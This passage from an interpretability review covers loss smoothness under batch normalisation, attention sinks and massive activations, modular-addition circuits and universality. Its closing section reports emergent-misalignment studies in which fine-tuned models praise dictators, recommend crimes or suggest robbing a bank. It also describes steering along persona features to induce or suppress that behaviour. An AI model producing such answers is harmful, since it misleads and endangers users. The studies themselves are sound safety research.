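Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother. A network learns by stepping in the direction that reduces its loss fastest. If that direction changes abruptly after a short distance, only small steps reliably reduce the loss. At various points in training, the researchers moved different distances in this direction and measured how much the loss and its gradient varied. Both varied less with batch normalisation. Every other kind of normalisation they tried also made the loss smoother.

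The formula for batch normalisation suggests why. A small change in *y* changes the output by roughly *γ* ÷ *σ* times as much, so if *σ* is 4 and *γ* is 1, the loss becomes about a quarter as sensitive to *y*. The loss becomes less sensitive only in some circumstances. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of *γ* being smaller than *σ*, but the method doesn't force a network to learn such a scale.

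The evidence for smoothness is also weaker than the evidence against covariate shift. Normalised networks have a smoother loss and train faster, but something else that normalisation does could cause both. A test like the noise experiment would be to keep the normalisation, make the loss rough again and check whether training slows down.

Rival accounts also need to be ruled out. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* suggests that at least part of the benefit comes from letting the network learn the length and direction of its weight vectors separately. Weight normalisation, which does this without batch averages, speeds up training in a similar way. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) describes another account, in which batch normalisation gives most layers little influence at the start of training in networks where a signal can bypass layers, so the network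 behaves like a shallower one. This could be how the loss becomes smoother, in which case the accounts don't compete. Even if smoothness fully explains the faster training, it doesn't explain why the trained network should do better on new data.

### Two oddities of language models

Many attention heads in language models give most of their attention to the first token of a text, even if it is a meaningless start marker. Researchers call this an attention sink. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) count a head as having a sink if the first token gets more than 30% of its attention on average, usually over 64 tokens. By that measure, 99% of heads in Llama 3 8B have a sink on ordinary text and 91% on random tokens.

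The usual explanation is that heads need a way to do nothing. A head turns its matching scores into weights with a function called softmax:

weight on token *j* = exp(score of *j*) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all tokens so far

The weights always add up to 1, so a head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. Suppose two tokens each have a score of 1, which gives each a weight of 0.5. If the text's first token is added with a score of 4, it gets a weight of 0.91 and the other two get 0.045 each. The head copies very little information from the first token, so its output is close to zero. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head in Llama 2 7B that seems to switch off in this way. It attends to a sink on Wikipedia text but not on computer code.

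The other oddity is massive activations, a handful of values that can be 100,000 times larger than the rest. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that in Llama 2 7B they occur in just two activation dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, and that their size hardly depends on the text.

### Why they looked like one phenomenon

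Sinks and massive activations usually appear on the same tokens, and they move together. In Mistral 7B, the massive activations can be at the first full stop instead of the first token. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that adding a start marker at the beginning of the text moves them from the full stop to the marker. Gu and colleagues trained a model to treat the first five tokens of its input as a fixed introduction that it didn't have to predict. The sink and the massive activations both appeared among those five tokens.

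There is also a plausible mechanism. Before an attention head or an MLP reads a token's vector *h*, most language models rescale it to a standard length:

normalised *h* = √*d* × *h* ÷ |*h*|

where *d* is the number of dimensions. In four dimensions, the vector (1000, 1, −2, 1) becomes about (2, 0.002, −0.004, 0.002), and (1000, −3, 1, 2) becomes almost exactly the same. One huge value thus wipes out nearly everything else about a token. Its key is then practically identical in every text, which makes it easy for a head to learn to attend to it.

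In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argued more broadly that massive activations cause both attention sinks and compression valleys, which are middle layers where the activations for a whole text vary mostly along one direction. In models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters, all three appeared in the same layers. In two Pythia models they also appeared at the same time in training, after about 1,000 steps.

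The link between massive activations and compression valleys follows largely from arithmetic. If the squared length of the first token's vector is 100 times that of all the others combined, at least 100 ÷ 101, or 99%, of the total squared length must lie along one direction. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues needed an experiment to test the link to sinks. In Llama 3 8B, they removed what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token. The massive activations never formed, the valley disappeared, and the share of heads with a sink fell from 85–100% to zero.

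This shows that the finished model needs that MLP output for its sinks. But as Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) point out in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, such experiments also change the direction of the first token's vector. The size of the activations may therefore not be what mattered. Also, the heads had learned to use massive activations because these were available in training, and a model trained without them might have formed sinks another way.

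### Retraining without massive activations

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, each with a different change to the standard design or training. The table shows some of the results. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Change | Heads with a sink | Largest activation | Perplexity |
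|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| An older type of MLP | 69.3% | 3,369 | 10.1 |
| Attention layers in place of MLPs | 73.9% | 637 | 10.8 |
| Extra normalisation after each attention block or MLP | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| The same, but normalising only queries and keys on input | 42.0% | 92 | 10.0 |
| A fixed squashing function in place of normalisation | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| No loss from the first 1,024 positions | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |

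The three changes to normalisation cut the largest activation by 86% to 98%, but the sinks remained and the models predicted text as well as before. Massive activations are therefore not necessary for sinks. In the models with the squashing function, heads still used the first token as a sink but identified it in a different way.

The last row shows the opposite pattern. When the models were trained only on predictions far into a text, sinks became much rarer and the largest activation grew tenfold. Together with the changes to normalisation, this is a double dissociation. The fall in sinks calls for some caution, however, because Gu and colleagues' measure usually covers only the first 64 tokens, where these models were not trained to make predictions. Their heads may still use the first token as a sink later in a text.

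The changes to the MLP test whether an apparently irrelevant choice makes a difference. In the standard design, massive activations have a fairly simple origin, an early MLP that contributes about

*λ* × (*s*·*h*)²

to each affected dimension. The direction *s* is nearly the same for all those dimensions, so they grow together whenever a token's normalised vector *h* lines up with it. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, even found that a single dimension of the MLP's input controls whether this happens. Yet large values still appeared in the models without MLPs, where they were smaller and built up over many layers. The MLP explains how massive activations arise in standard models, but it isn't the reason that models develop them.

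A design change can also hide massive activations without preventing them, as an earlier experiment by Gu and colleagues suggests. They moved the normalisation from before each block to after it, in models with about 60 million parameters. The share of heads with a sink fell only from 18.2% to 13.5%. The massive activations seemed to have gone because the normalisation removed them, but they were still present just before it. An extra normalisation step might hide large values in a similar way. The squashing function is a cleaner test because it acts on each number separately, so one huge value can't shrink the others.

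Researchers disagree about whether that change harms performance. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, tried the same kind of function in models with 2 billion parameters. Training broke down unless they used a low learning rate, and even then the loss was about 0.26 higher, equivalent to about 30% higher perplexity. The two groups used different model sizes and training settings, and neither group's result explains why the other's differs. Since the models in the table performed normally, their sinks still count as evidence that massive activations are dispensable.

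### Giving heads another way to switch off

If sinks exist because attention weights must add up to 1, relaxing that rule should remove them. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a function that weights each token independently of the others. Only 0.4% of heads then had a sink, and the models had no massive activations. When they kept the new function but rescaled the weights to add up to 1, the share of heads with a sink rose to 30.2%. The sinks therefore depended on the rule about the total, not on the exact shape of softmax. The result held in a model with a billion parameters, whose loss rose only from 3.07 to 3.10.

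They also tested a design that kept softmax but gave every head an extra learned key to attend to, which added nothing to the output. The sinks moved from the first token to the extra key, and again there were no massive activations. In a control, they replaced the extra key with a learned vector added to the output. The sinks stayed on the first token, so extra parameters alone were not enough to move them.

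A gate that multiplies a head's output by a number that depends on the current token also works, because the output can then be reduced directly. In Sun, Canziani and colleagues' models, these gates cut the share of heads with a sink from 46.0% to 6.4% and the largest activation from 3,818 to 186. Gates with a fixed setting left the share at 41.3%. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) found no sinks in gated models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. *Softpick* (2025) changes softmax so that attention weights can be zero, and reports that both sinks and massive activations disappeared.

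Changes to normalisation thus remove massive activations and spare the sinks, whereas changes that make sinks unnecessary tend to remove both. This would make sense if sinks came first and massive activations were one way for a model to produce or cope with them. Chen and colleagues propose a reason for this order that involves training. The gradient that reaches token *s* through the information heads copy from it is

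sum over later tokens *t* of (attention from *t* to *s*) × (gradient at *t*)

A token that all the others attend to collects gradients from the whole text. In the models examined, the first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens. Normalisation divides a gradient by roughly the size of the activations it passes through, so very large activations at that token would shrink this large gradient before it reaches the rest of the network.

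One experiment tested whether gradients contribute to massive activations by altering how they flow back through the copied information, mainly for tokens like the first one. In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, the first token's gradient fell from about 40 times the average to about 6 times. Massive activations shrank a great deal, but the sinks remained. The alteration also changed the heads' outputs, but a control model trained with only the gradients changed gave the same result. This is good evidence that gradients contribute to massive activations, at least in small models of this type. That explanation fits less easily with the models that had fewer sinks but much larger activations after training on long contexts.

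Sinks and massive activations occur together in standard models and partly share a cause, because both are affected by the requirement that attention weights sum to 1. But in some designs each can occur without the other. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' claim that massive activations cause sinks is therefore best read as a claim about how fully trained standard models work.

### Large activations on other tokens

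Some of the disagreement comes from putting different kinds of large activation under one name. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, changed both softmax and the training algorithm. Their version of softmax adds 1 to the sum in the denominator, so a head can give every token a low weight. Their training algorithm, OrthoAdam, is a variant of Adam, the usual choice. Adam adjusts the step size separately for each weight, which can favour particular dimensions, and OrthoAdam avoids this by mixing the dimensions first. The table gives the results for a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters, with the largest activations averaged across layers:

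| Change | First token gets the most attention | Largest activation, first token | Largest activation, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% of cases | 7,018 | 1,015 |
| New softmax | 2% | 1,134 | 968 |
| OrthoAdam | 42% | 4,285 | 433 |
| Both | 2% | 318 | 262 |

Kaul and colleagues conclude that sinks and large activations are unrelated. The table supports this only for tokens after the first, where large activations hardly change when the sinks disappear. With the new softmax, the first token's largest activation falls to about the level of the others, so most of its excess depends on the sink. OrthoAdam alone leaves the first token's largest activation ten times as high as that of the other tokens.

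When Kaul and colleagues kept both changes but let the normalisation learn a separate scale for each dimension, the large activations came back, so the training algorithm isn't the whole cause of the remaining large activations either.

Qiu and colleagues call the large values found on most tokens residual sinks. These residual sinks persist in two recent models that have no massive activations: OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which gives heads a built-in sink, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, which uses gates. There may also be more than one kind of attention sink. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes sinks on other tokens in some models and argues that they differ fundamentally from those at the start of a text.

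Qiu and colleagues nevertheless offer a new unifying account, in which all these outliers rescale other values. A high score for the first token shrinks the weights on the other tokens, and a huge value in one dimension shrinks the other dimensions when the model normalises the vector. They predicted that models with a direct way to rescale would need fewer outliers. A gate on attention reduced the attention sinks, but the residual sinks remained until the researchers added a second gate after the normalisation. The largest activation was about 6,000 in the standard model, 2,800 with the first gate and 430 with both, and the loss improved slightly with each gate. Both kinds of outlier seem to rescale other values, but in different parts of the network, and removing the need for one doesn't remove the other.

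## Whether networks that solve the same task use the same algorithm

Splitting errors, where researchers count one mechanism as several, are easiest to study in small networks that do simple mathematics. Researchers know exactly what such a network has to compute and can train hundreds of copies. They can also use these networks to test the universality hypothesis, which says that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. If the hypothesis is true, much of what researchers learn from one model will apply to others; otherwise, they may have to start again with each new model.

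### Adding on a circle

In modular addition, the count returns to 0 on reaching a number p, called the modulus. Clocks work this way with p = 12, so six hours after 8 o'clock it is 2 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised those pairs, but it needed about 10,000 passes through them before it could add the rest. By then it had learned a method based on rotation:

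1. The network places each number on a circle, turning a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb). Here w = 2πk/p, where k is a whole number called the frequency.
2. It combines the two positions with the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. It scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

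On a clock with k = 1, w is 30°, so 8 sits at 240° and 6 at 180°. Their cosines are −0.5 and −1, and their sines are −0.87 and 0. The identities give a cosine of (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5 and a sine of (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, the position of 2. The answer 2 therefore gets a score of 1. The answer 3 gets 0.87, and the answer 8, on the opposite side of the clock, gets −1.

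When 113 numbers are placed on a single circle, the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answers score 0.998, which leaves almost no margin for error. The network added the scores from five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer one too high scores about −2, because most of these circles place consecutive numbers far apart.

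Scores of this form explained 95% of the variation in the network's output. Ablating the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, whereas ablating all the others slightly improved it.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Step 2 requires the network to multiply a function of a by a function of b. An attention head can do this because it multiplies information copied from one token by a weight that may depend on another. To find out what happens when attention can't do this multiplication, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one that always gave the tokens equal weight. They called Nanda and colleagues' method the Clock, and concluded that the transformer with fixed attention used a different method, which they called the Pizza.

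The Pizza starts with the same circles but takes the average of the two points, which lies inside the circle:

average = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

For 8 and 6 on the clock, the average lies at 210°, at 0.87 of the distance from the centre to the edge. Doubling 210° gives 420°, or 60°, which is again the position of 2. The MLP can double an angle *t* approximately without multiplying anything, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. Trained networks use a more complicated version of this trick. The score for each answer becomes

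|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

which is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. For 8 and 2, which are on opposite sides of the clock, the factor is zero. The average is at the centre, as it is for 9 and 3, so this circle can't distinguish between two sums with different answers. Other circles can make up for it, since they place the numbers differently.

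Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only one circle at a time. In the transformer with fixed attention, accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between a and b, whereas in the ordinary transformer it didn't depend on the difference. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores that a single circle produced in the fixed-attention transformer. The Clock formula, which leaves out the difference between a and b, still explained about 75%, so a formula can fit quite well even when it omits an important variable.

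They also used two measures to classify networks automatically. Gradient symmetricity is high if small changes to a's vector and b's vector affect the output in the same way, as in the Pizza. It was 99% for the fixed-attention transformer and 33% for the ordinary one. Distance irrelevance is high if the score for the right answer doesn't depend on the difference between a and b, as in the Clock. It was 0.17 for the fixed-attention transformer and 0.85 for the ordinary one.

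To see what moves a network from one method to the other, Zhong and colleagues mixed the two kinds of attention:

attention = *α* × learned weights + (1 − *α*) × equal weights

As *α* rose, networks switched quite sharply from the Pizza to the Clock. Wider networks switched at a higher *α*, perhaps because extra width helps the rest of the network more than it helps attention. Some networks fell in between, possibly because some of their circles worked as Clocks and others as Pizzas. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, passed a strict test for having circles. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work.

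### From numbers to shuffles

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of things with a rule for combining any two of them and a way to undo each one. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards also form a group, where two shuffles are combined by doing one after the other. Unlike in addition, the order matters. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed a single algorithm for all finite groups.

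Their algorithm relies on representations, which assign a matrix to each member of a group so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined member. A network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes a candidate answer c. If c is correct, this leaves the identity matrix, which changes nothing. The network's score for c is the trace, or the sum of the diagonal entries, which is largest for the identity matrix. In modular addition the matrices are rotations and the trace is

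2cos(w(a + b − c))

This is twice the score that Nanda and colleagues found, so their method is a special case of the proposal.

In a network trained on the shuffles of five cards, two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the output. But networks that started from different random weights learned different representations, and differed in how many they learned and in what order. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks share a general method (weak universality) but not the circuits that carry it out (strong universality).

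Stander and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of network and explained it differently, using cosets. One coset is the set of 24 shuffles that move the top card to third place. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) reports that Stander and colleagues found neurons whose two inputs cancel out when the combined shuffle belongs to a particular coset. When it doesn't belong, the network's output shifts towards the shuffles outside that coset. Enough neurons with different cosets can narrow the answer down to one shuffle, without any obvious matrix multiplication.

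Wu and colleagues found a structure in the weights that explains both accounts. With four cards, for example, each card can be pictured as a corner of a tetrahedron. Shuffling the cards rearranges the corners, and a representation matrix describes that movement. With five cards, the figure has five corners in four dimensions. A neuron's response to a shuffle depends on where the shuffle sends one particular corner, so the neuron responds equally to all shuffles that send that corner to the same place. These shuffles form a coset, which fits what Stander and colleagues observed. The response is also a combination of the representation matrix's entries, as Chughtai and colleagues observed.

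The two groups had therefore described different properties of the same weights. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's response to one of its inputs has both properties exactly when it has the corner structure. The corners also explain why networks learn one four-dimensional representation of the shuffles much more often than another. The more common representation needs a figure with only five corners, while the other needs at least ten. A complete circuit uses a neuron for every pair of corners, so five corners take 25 neurons and ten take 100.

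### Proving how accurate a network must be

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by using them to prove that a network reaches at least some level of accuracy. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A program uses the explanation and the network's weights to build an idealised network that works exactly as the explanation describes.
2. For each pair of inputs, the program calculates a minimum for the idealised network's margin, the gap between its scores for the right answer and for the best wrong one.
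3. It calculates a maximum for how much the real network could reduce that gap.
4. It counts the pairs for which the margin is larger than the possible reduction. The real network must answer these correctly.

If the idealised margin is 5 and the real network can reduce it by at most 2, the real margin is at least 3 and the network's answer is right. If the reduction could be as large as 6, the program can't count that pair as correct, even though the real network may answer it correctly. The bound has to be valid even when the explanation is wrong, so a bad explanation can lower the bound but can't raise it above the true accuracy.

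Trying all 14,400 pairs of shuffles would give the exact accuracy without any explanation, so a good explanation should make the proof shorter. In Wu and colleagues' account, the idealised network has the same margin for every pair, so testing one pair is enough. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, while trying every pair took 2.20 seconds.

The researchers trained 100 networks. In 45 of them, they found specific departures from their explanation, such as missing pairs of corners, and the bound was essentially zero. In the other 55, the bound averaged 91.7%, and it was at least 95% for 45 of those. The coset account gave a bound of zero for all 100 networks, even though they all had the coset property.

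A bound is a stricter test than a good fit because a fit averages over the inputs. An explanation can account for 95% of the variation in the scores while the remaining 5% determines which answer scores highest. Calculating the bound means assuming the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. The coset account specifies when a neuron's inputs cancel, but not how strongly the neuron responds otherwise. If that response were also often close to zero, the network would make mistakes.

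A wrong explanation can also pass intervention tests. Stander and colleagues had tested their coset account with a series of interventions. Wu and colleagues repeated these on a network for which that account could not be right, and the results still appeared to support it. Passing these interventions was therefore only weak support for an explanation, although failing them could have counted against one.

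A low bound is not strong evidence against an explanation, because the person who turned the explanation into a proof may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions. Several circuits can fit the same behaviour, so a high bound does not rule out other explanations. Turning an explanation into a proof would also be much harder for a language model, because no one has a complete mathematical description of its task.

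### One scheme behind the Clock and the Pizza

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are both versions of one abstract algorithm. They model it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

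A neuron can test such a condition if its frequency divides the modulus. With modulus 66 and frequency 11, the wave cos(2π × 11a/66) has the same value for all numbers with the same remainder after division by 6. With modulus 67, no frequency does this exactly, but a wave of frequency 11 that peaks at 1 when a is 0 still reaches 0.996 at 6 and 61. McCracken and colleagues call a group of numbers for which the wave has similar values an approximate coset. In their scheme, each frequency gives some approximate cosets higher scores than others, and the right answer is the number that scores highly at every frequency.

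They found that first-layer neurons in Clock networks, Pizza networks and plain MLPs nearly all receive an input of the form

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

where φ and φ′ shift the two waves. In most settings, replacing the first-layer neurons with waves of this form did not reduce accuracy. McCracken and colleagues also predicted that a network needs a number of frequencies roughly proportional to the logarithm of the modulus, and their counts fitted this well. The prediction holds for networks that have several layers or learn their own vectors for the numbers. One-layer networks that receive the numbers as bare labels learn about half as many frequencies as the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why the others need so few.

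The approximate cosets add little evidence. McCracken and colleagues first expected exact cosets, then widened the definition when networks often learned only one frequency that divided the modulus. Under the wider definition, the peak of any such wave covers an approximate coset, so a neuron that follows a wave must have one. Two other claims could have failed: that neurons follow single waves and that the number of frequencies grows slowly.

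In a second paper, some of the same researchers argued that the two kinds of transformer are almost identical even at a lower level. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined the shifts φ and φ′. If they are equal in every neuron, the neurons' inputs depend only on the sum of the two points, just as in the Pizza:

(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ

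All the inputs from one circle then vary along two dimensions. If the shifts are unrelated, the inputs vary along four, because they preserve the positions of both points. Two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation in transformers with fixed attention and with ordinary attention, including a network that Zhong and colleagues had described as a Clock. An MLP that received the two numbers' vectors side by side needed four. Adding the two points turns the four-dimensional version into the two-dimensional one, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues regard all these networks as members of one family. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

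Their own measurements do not fully rule out the original distinction. The two kinds of transformer were fairly close on distance irrelevance, with a statistical distance of 0.21 compared with 1.25 between the two most different designs. But they were further apart on gradient symmetricity, with a distance of 0.78 out of a maximum of 1.35. They also found that a few neurons in transformers with ordinary attention received a wave that depends directly on a + b, which they attribute to attention acting as a weak form of multiplication. Replacing the attention weights in a trained Clock network with their averages would be a more decisive test. If the network stayed accurate, the multiplication would not be necessary.

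*On the geometry and topology of representations* argues at one point that neither transformer simply adds the two vectors, which is hard to reconcile with the main result. The two papers also share most of their authors, so they don't provide independent support for each other.

### Where the unity holds

How many algorithms there are depends on how much detail the description includes:

| Description | Do Clock and Pizza networks agree? |
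|---|---|
| Place the numbers on circles, combine them, and add up the scores from several frequencies | Yes |
| The MLP's inputs depend almost entirely on the sum of the two points | Yes, according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
| Both numbers affect the output symmetrically | Much more so in Pizza networks |
| The network uses particular frequencies | No, and these can differ between seeds of one design |

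The similarity is clearest in the first row, where the networks share the algorithm's general plan. Other designs seem to use this plan too. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating model trained to do modular addition with pictures combines waves using the same trigonometric identities. It is less clear whether the many networks in which Zhong and colleagues found no circles also follow the plan.

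The coset and representation accounts are the clearer case of researchers counting two descriptions as two mechanisms, because both are true of the same neurons. The Clock and the Pizza still differ measurably, and the difference can matter. If someone damages a network so that only one circle is left, the general plan doesn't predict which sums it will get wrong, but the Pizza formula predicts errors when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle. The general plan may be enough for someone who only wants to know what to look for in a new network.

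### From one trained model to another

The same problem arises when researchers find a mechanism in one language model and want to know whether other models have it. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field has no agreed basis for deciding this. An attention head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so finding the "same" head in another model can't mean finding one with the same number. Trott proposes five ways in which mechanisms in two models might correspond:

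- **Function:** they do the same job.
- **Development:** they appear at a similar point in training.
- **Position:** they are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- **Relation:** they interact with other components in the same way, as an induction head does with a previous-token head.
- **Configuration:** they occupy similar regions in the space of weights or activations.

Trott studied the development and position of previous-token heads in Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds per size. At 16 points in training, Trott ran the models on sentences from ten English stories and measured how much of each head's attention went to the previous token.

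The heads emerged at nearly the same time in all 36 models, after about 1,000 training steps or 2 billion tokens. A single curve explained 95% of the variation in the strength of each model's strongest such head over training. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same model size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. These correlations are less impressive than the shared timing, because any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly. In larger models, the heads appeared slightly earlier, developed faster and ended up stronger.

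The heads' positions were much less consistent. In the smallest models, they tended to form in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others, and across sizes they tended only weakly towards the middle layers. Researchers who studied only one seed might have reported the layer as a fact about the design. Timing would have been a safer generalisation for these heads, but not for the representations in Chughtai and colleagues' work, which the networks learned in different orders with different seeds.

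Trott identified the heads only by where they attend and didn't test what they contribute to the model's predictions. The study therefore doesn't show whether the heads have the same function, and Trott considers a shared function the minimum for calling two mechanisms the same. Heads that attend in the same way might still function differently, since some heads in the HAPAX model attended to the expected token without copying it.

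Trott accepts that two mechanisms probably only have to correspond in function, but argues that the other kinds of correspondence make a match more convincing and help to explain differences. The modular addition networks support this argument. They all have the same function in the sense that they produce the right sums, so researchers could compare their methods only by looking at how the networks compute those sums.

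Trott argues that the field mostly aims at findings that generalise across models, and that its work would be much harder without them, though some researchers may only want to understand one particular model. Automated tools might reduce the need for such findings by identifying the circuits in every new model. But someone would still have to judge whether two of those circuits are the same, and Trott's categories are meant to help with that.

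Trott also concedes that the heads are simple and the models closely related. Trott deliberately chose an easy case, reasoning that findings that don't generalise between seeds of one design are unlikely to generalise further. The success on timing is therefore a reason to try harder cases, such as whole circuits or models trained on different data, but it doesn't show whether findings generalise in those cases.

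The most practical objection is that developers usually release only one finished version of a model, without other seeds or training snapshots. Trott agrees and adds that the available models are not a representative sample of possible ones, because developers build them for their own research or commercial purposes. Researchers can use the few model families that come with seeds or snapshots, and they can compare positions without any snapshots. But for most large models, nobody outside the developer can check which details of a mechanism another seed would reproduce.

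## Emergent misalignment as one persona or several mechanisms

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security holes and didn't mention them. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small dataset.) Afterwards the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when people asked about subjects unrelated to code. They named this effect emergent misalignment. Most of the misbehaviour disappeared when they presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, so the model must have generalised from something other than the code itself.

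*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. In most studies a second language model grades each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The rate depends heavily on the questions and the grader, so comparisons are safest within a single study.

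In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect by training models on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. The effect also appeared in models without safety training, and in models trained on a score for each answer instead of written examples. A score carries much less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the training draws on something already in the model.

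### The persona account

Language models learn from text by many kinds of people, so they can imitate many characters, or personas. According to the persona account, bad answers in the fine-tuning data are evidence about who is writing, and the model begins to write like that person on every subject. A single change would then explain misbehaviour on questions about money, medicine and politics. It would also explain why the security course made a difference, since a teacher who supplies insecure code as an example doesn't seem malicious.

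Wang and colleagues looked for such a persona among the features of a sparse autoencoder:

1. They trained the autoencoder on activations from a middle layer of GPT-4o, which gave them 2.1 million features.
2. They ran the model on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen.
3. They steered the original model along each of the top 1,000 features and measured how misaligned its answers became.
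4. They kept the ten features with the strongest effect at a strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent, and examined the texts that activated each one most.

The most powerful feature was one for toxic characters. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. It was active in every misaligned model the researchers examined. After training that rewarded bad answers, references to a "bad boy persona" also appeared in the working that some reasoning models write out before they answer.

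This is good evidence that persona features can control misalignment, but weaker evidence that one persona is responsible, because Wang and colleagues used ten features and chose them for their control over misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure on four open models. In Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, steering along one feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. As a control, they steered three of the models along 50 random features from the same ranking, which produced almost no coherent misalignment.

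However, only about a fifth of the features that Vetter and colleagues selected by their meaning caused misalignment, and those features didn't all cause the same kind. On one prompt, the three strongest features in Gemma 2 produced a demand for worship, a lecture on the proper roles of men and women, and a speech to rally the masses. The features that caused the most misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 also didn't consistently remove it from models fine-tuned on different subjects. If one persona causes all these behaviours, it has several parts that researchers can switch on separately.

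### A direction shared across fine-tunes

In 2025, Soligo and colleagues made a stronger claim for a single shared mechanism. They computed a misalignment direction for each fine-tuned model by comparing its activations on misaligned and aligned answers. The directions from models fine-tuned on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8, and ablating one model's direction in another model reduced the second model's misalignment.

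Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, asked whether such models also share components. They fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, one on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports advice. For each fine-tuned model, they copied the outputs of 368 attention heads into the original model, one head at a time, and ranked the heads by how far this moved the activations along the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. If the rankings were unrelated, the chance of even one such overlap would be less than one in a thousand.

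Restoring the original outputs of the top five heads lowered misalignment from 50.7% to 12.5% in the finance model, from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model and from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model. Restoring random heads from the same layers left the rates at 55.3%, 42.6% and 33.5%. These figures come from only nine prompts. All three models also started from the same weights, and some heads might change a lot in any fine-tuning. Ranking the heads in a model fine-tuned on good advice would show how many of the three heads are specific to misalignment.

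### Removing the persona before it can form

A direction computed from a misaligned model might be a by-product of the misalignment. Nadaf avoided this problem by looking for the persona in an untouched model, Qwen2.5-14B, before any fine-tuning:

1. The model wrote an answer under a neutral prompt.
2. It then read this answer twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as carefully cautious. The words of the answer were identical, so the activations could differ only because of the supposed speaker.
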